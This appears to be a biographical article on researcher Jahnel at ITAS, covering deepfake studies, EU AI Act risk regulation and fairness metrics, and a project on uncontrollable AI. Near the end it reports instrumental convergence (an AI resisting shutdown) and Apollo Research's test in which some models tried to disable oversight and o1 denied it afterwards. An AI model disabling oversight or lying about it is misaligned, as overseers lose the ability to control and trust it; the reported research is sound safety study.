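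Later in 2021 Jahnel led ITAS's part in a small follow-up project with computer scientists, lawyers and social researchers at KIT. ITAS's *Interdisciplinary approaches to deepfakes* lists the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella body of Germany's large research centres, as the funder. The researchers wanted to study how users see deepfakes and to find gaps in the proposed rules. Studying users was a sensible addition, because the STOA team had relied on literature and experts.

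By 2026 her emphasis had shifted from democracy to the people in the videos. In KIT (2026) Jahnel cited studies that found that about 98 percent of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99 percent of those showed women or girls. The STOA team had already noted in 2021 that this was the technology's main use, even though publicity focused on disinformation. Researchers can count only the deepfakes they find, and criminals who clone a voice to trick a company's accountant by phone do not post the recording online, so the pornographic share of all deepfakes is probably lower than 98 percent.

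## AI regulation, uncontrollable AI and her current role

Alongside the deepfake study, Jahnel worked on the broader question in AI law of who decides how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. She did this with Carsten Orwat, Anja Folberth, Jascha Bareis and Christian Wadephul, who were all at ITAS when the work began. Nobody outside the group knows which parts of their joint papers are hers.

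Their first joint text was a reply to the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which proposed regulating AI according to its risks. In *Risikoregulierung der KI*, Orwat, Folberth and colleagues (2020) agreed with the Commission that people often cannot trace how software reached a decision about them and so struggle to enforce their rights. But they doubted that authorities knew enough to sort AI systems by risk. Companies hold most of the information about how often a system makes mistakes and how many people it affects, and society has not agreed on how to judge the harm. The five thought this called for the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act on serious signs of danger without waiting for proof.

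They contrasted AI with fields in which natural science can determine risks fairly objectively. Jahnel had been more critical of conventional risk assessment in 2015, when she argued that facts and values are entangled there too.

### A review of the regulatory debate

The group then looked at other academics' proposals. *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (2022), by Folberth, Jahnel and their colleagues, is a systematic review of 73 peer-reviewed journal articles on AI regulation published between 2016 and 2020.

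The team sorted the articles by the harms discussed, the people considered responsible for regulation and the measures recommended. These measures included bans, approval procedures, technical standards and duties to disclose information. The two general approaches that stood out were risk-based rules, under which a company's duties grow with the risk of its product, and principle-based rules, which set the same basic requirements for every product. The team found the debate immature and still unclear on many points.

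The review period ended nearly four months before the Commission published its draft AI Act and almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the 73 articles could not cover either. The team therefore compared the proposals with the draft to show where the Commission's approach was strong or weak.

### How the AI Act sorts risks

Jahnel's other 2022 paper, *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, criticized that approach and dealt with the Commission's draft. A revised version, *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024), took account of the final Act. It appeared in August 2024 in *NanoEthics*, which had also published Jahnel's 2015 article.

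The Act bans a few practices, including certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring and predictive policing. High-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or rates borrowers, are allowed, but their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make sure that people can oversee the system. Chatbots and image generators are mostly subject to transparency duties, and everything else is covered only by voluntary codes of conduct.

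The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can be built into many products. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risks", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is easy to check, but the amount of computation used in training indicates little about how a model affects people's rights.

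### Rights without a safe dose

Toxicologists can look for the dose below which test animals show no harm, but no experiment can find a similar threshold for a right. For example, even if research explains why a hiring program rejects more women than men, it cannot determine how large a difference a society should tolerate. Orwat and colleagues call the underlying problem normative ambiguity, meaning that the people involved in regulation disagree about which values apply, what they mean and which should take priority.

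They illustrate it with four values, beginning with human dignity. German constitutional law forbids treating a person as a mere object, and a program that judges someone only by statistics about other people may do that. But nobody has turned the principle into a test that an engineer could apply to a credit score.

Privacy seems easier because computer scientists have ways to measure it, but k-anonymity, one of these measures, covers only part of what Germany's Constitutional Court protected in its 1983 census judgment. K-anonymity requires each person's record in a dataset to look the same as at least $k-1$ others, so it measures how well a person is hidden. The judgment also protects people from having to adapt their behaviour because they do not know what others have recorded about them, which can happen even when a dataset scores well on k-anonymity.

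The common good is the vaguest of the four. Harm to it could include the loss of services based on solidarity, for instance if AI lets health services differentiate more finely between people. The authors doubt that the Act protects the common good at all.

### Fairness in numbers

The remaining value, fairness, shows most clearly why calculation cannot replace a value choice. Developers have proposed many measures of it, most of them based on error rates. Suppose that a program predicts which released prisoners will commit another crime, and that two groups of 1,000 prisoners differ in how many do. The numbers are invented:

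| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Prisoners the program flags | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged prisoners who reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged prisoners who do not | 100 | 50 |

In both groups, 75 percent of the flagged prisoners reoffend, and the program catches 60 percent of all reoffenders. By these two measures it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 harmless people in group A, or 20 percent, and only 50 of the 750 in group B, or about 7 percent.

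Better programming alone would not remove this gap. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of flagged people who reoffend and $s$ the share of reoffenders whom the program catches. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags is then:

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot s$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If $p$ differs between the groups while $v$ and $s$ are the same, $f$ must also differ, unless the program never flags a harmless person or catches nobody. The developer can make $f$ equal, but must then accept a difference in $v$ or $s$. A harmless prisoner in group A has good reason to call the program unfair because $f$ differs, but its maker can also correctly answer that a flag means the same in both groups because $v$ is equal.

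The choice of fairness measure also depends on the field. Orwat and colleagues point out that doctors usually try hardest not to miss a disease, while criminal courts try hardest not to convict the innocent. A single measure for all AI systems would ignore such differences.

Their more basic objection is that anyone who compares error rates has already accepted that a program may judge people by data about others. In a case about automated credit decisions, a Finnish tribunal held that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for assessing one applicant's creditworthiness. An employee who interviewed the applicant could consider her own situation, though employees have their own prejudices and are harder to audit than software.

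### Who makes the choices

The AI Act divides these decisions among many bodies. The Commission maintains the list of high-risk uses. Providers of most high-risk systems check for themselves whether they comply, and a provider may, within limits, conclude that its product is not high-risk. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

The Commission can ask the three private European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write technical standards, and authorities presume that a company that follows them complies with the Act. Such a standard could specify a fairness measure and a maximum error rate for the prisoner program. If it covers only procedures, such as how to document risks, the program's maker has to decide which error rate is "appropriate" and which remaining risk is "acceptable".

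Orwat and colleagues consider this the wrong division of labour. Courts and parliaments normally decide when the state may restrict a right. They ask whether the restriction serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would be enough and whether the benefit justifies the harm. A company would weigh other people's rights against its own profit. It will also tend to try to improve its product and seldom ask whether anyone should use such software at all. Standards bodies are not elected, have little experience with fundamental rights and often hear more from industry than from the people affected.

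The arrangement has drawbacks for companies too. A firm may judge its product acceptable, sell it for two years and then learn that a supervisory authority disagrees. And if every firm decides for itself what is acceptable, people with the same rights get different levels of protection.

The authors want democratic bodies to settle the main value questions in public before anyone delegates the rest. Jahnel made a similar proposal in 2015, in which officials would decide such questions before scientists assessed a nanomaterial. The Act leaves some room for this approach, since the Commission can issue guidelines and, where standards are missing or inadequate, write specifications itself. It is still open how much say the public will have in these.

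### The case for regulating by risk

Supporters of the Act's approach can argue that an authority with a small staff should inspect software that decides on loans before it inspects spam filters, and that the makers of spam filters should not have to run a risk management system. The approach also has an advantage over older laws against discrimination, which mainly help people who can show that someone has wronged them. An applicant may never learn that a program rejected her, so it makes sense to check the program before a company uses it.

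The alternative would be to give everyone the same protection regardless of the assumed risk. According to Orwat and colleagues, the Commission thought this would enforce existing fundamental rights law more effectively, but rejected it because of the cost to companies and authorities. They see that decision as a value choice, because it accepts some violations of rights in return for innovation and lower costs. People harmed by a system below the high-risk threshold get less protection, even though their rights are the same.

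This criticism is fair, but principle-based rules would not remove normative ambiguity. If a law required all AI to be fair, someone would still have to choose between the measures in the prisoner example. The paper's argument is therefore stronger against delegating value choices than against risk categories themselves.

There are also arguments for the delegation. An elected parliament voted for it, and no parliament can set error rates for thousands of products. Orwat and his co-authors also argue that society must revise its balance between rights as AI changes, which is difficult if the details are written into a statute. Their objection to delegation is stronger for decisions that affect many products at once, such as whether police may use risk scores for individuals or which kind of error matters more in a given field. Parliaments can debate these without knowing how the software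 works.

### The project on uncontrollable AI

From 2024 to 2025, Jahnel coordinated a project on whether AI could escape human control and become an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Reinhard Heil led the project, and Clemens Ackerl and Bareis were the other team members, according to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded the project. Jahnel's role beyond organising the work is unconfirmed.

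The team planned to review the literature first and then run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Finally, the researchers would interview experts to test the results and relate them to Germany.

In its call for tenders *Existential risk of AI*, ITAS offered up to 70,000 euros for an outside report, due in September 2025, on the conditions under which people could lose control of AI. The experts were to identify which dangerous capabilities AI systems already had, explain how to test for them, and separate verified knowledge from conjecture.

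Some of ITAS's questions concerned instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A program meant to win at chess and one meant to cure a disease could both do better with more computing power, and neither can finish its task if someone switches it off. The argument does not require an AI to be conscious or to hate people. ITAS asked whether instrumental convergence was an assumption or a necessary consequence of how advanced AI is built, and whether there was any evidence for it.

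A sister project dealt with systemic risks, which arise from interactions across a society or infrastructure. Its own call for tenders, ITAS's *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, covered what could go wrong when many AI agents interact and the lessons of earlier accidents. One example was the role of high-frequency trading programs in a flash crash, a sudden collapse of market prices.

Few results have been published so far. ITAS lists a literature review from January 2026, a four-page 2024 article in *TATuP* (a German journal for technology assessment), and several talks. It lists no results from the Delphi survey or the interviews, and it is unconfirmed whether either took place. It is also unconfirmed whether the outside report, which its authors were supposed to publish themselves, was ever published.

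### "AI going rogue?"

The project's main known result is the literature review *AI going rogue?* (2026), in which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined what academics assume when they write about existential risks from AI. Jahnel is not one of its authors, so its conclusions are not evidence of her own opinion. The three researchers searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates and, after reading the abstracts, another 78 records. They then read the remaining 110 papers and excluded 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the researchers read each paper in the final sample.

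Many papers described AI as a rival to humans and measured its progress by games and benchmarks. Many linked the loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states, usually without showing how software could acquire them. Numerical forecasts were also common, and the reviewers thought they made speculation look like measurement. Several papers cited a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061, and one philosopher argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

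Bareis and his co-authors found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, money and political conditions that AI depends on. One of the exceptions was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow the growth of machine intelligence. They concluded that the predicted catastrophes were too speculative to be a priority for policymakers, who should focus on present problems such as the power of large technology companies.

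The review makes a good case that much of this literature is careless, but it is weaker as an argument about the risk itself, since a badly argued prediction can still come true. The sample is also a poor guide to the best arguments, because much technical research on AI safety first appears as preprints or company reports, which a search of the two databases largely misses. The authors chose these databases for their academic standards, while noting that publications without peer review dominate the debate. They acknowledge that their sample does not include every scientific view, but they stress the omission of critics of existential-risk claims.

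The search is also more than two years old, and researchers have since observed AI agents acting against restrictions in safety tests. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, gave models a goal and let them discover an oversight mechanism that stood in its way (*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, December 2024). Some models tried to disable the mechanism in some runs. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 after such behaviour, it mostly kept denying what it had done. The scenarios were artificial, but they show that one part of the problem, software that undermines its own supervision, can now be observed.

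Other researchers at ITAS see less of a conflict between present and future dangers. In *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention...*, a 2026 conference paper, Orwat, Staab and Gazos asked whether concern about extinction leads people to overlook systemic risks. They noted that the AI Act already counts loss of control as a systemic risk, but treats such risks as caused by a single provider or user. They think the Act neglects harm that builds up through interactions between many systems and people, and that research on such processes could also help explain how an existential catastrophe might develop.

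### Present post and latest work

Jahnel was probably still at KIT in 2026, when the university published her comments on deepfakes. Her exact job title and research group are unconfirmed. The most likely group is "Digital Technologies and Societal Change", because its contact person, Heil, led two projects she worked on. In November 2026, the group's ITAS page named only Heil, which neither confirms nor rules out Jahnel's membership.

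Her latest known scholarly publication is the *NanoEthics* article of August 2024. She may have written uncredited reports or project documents since then.
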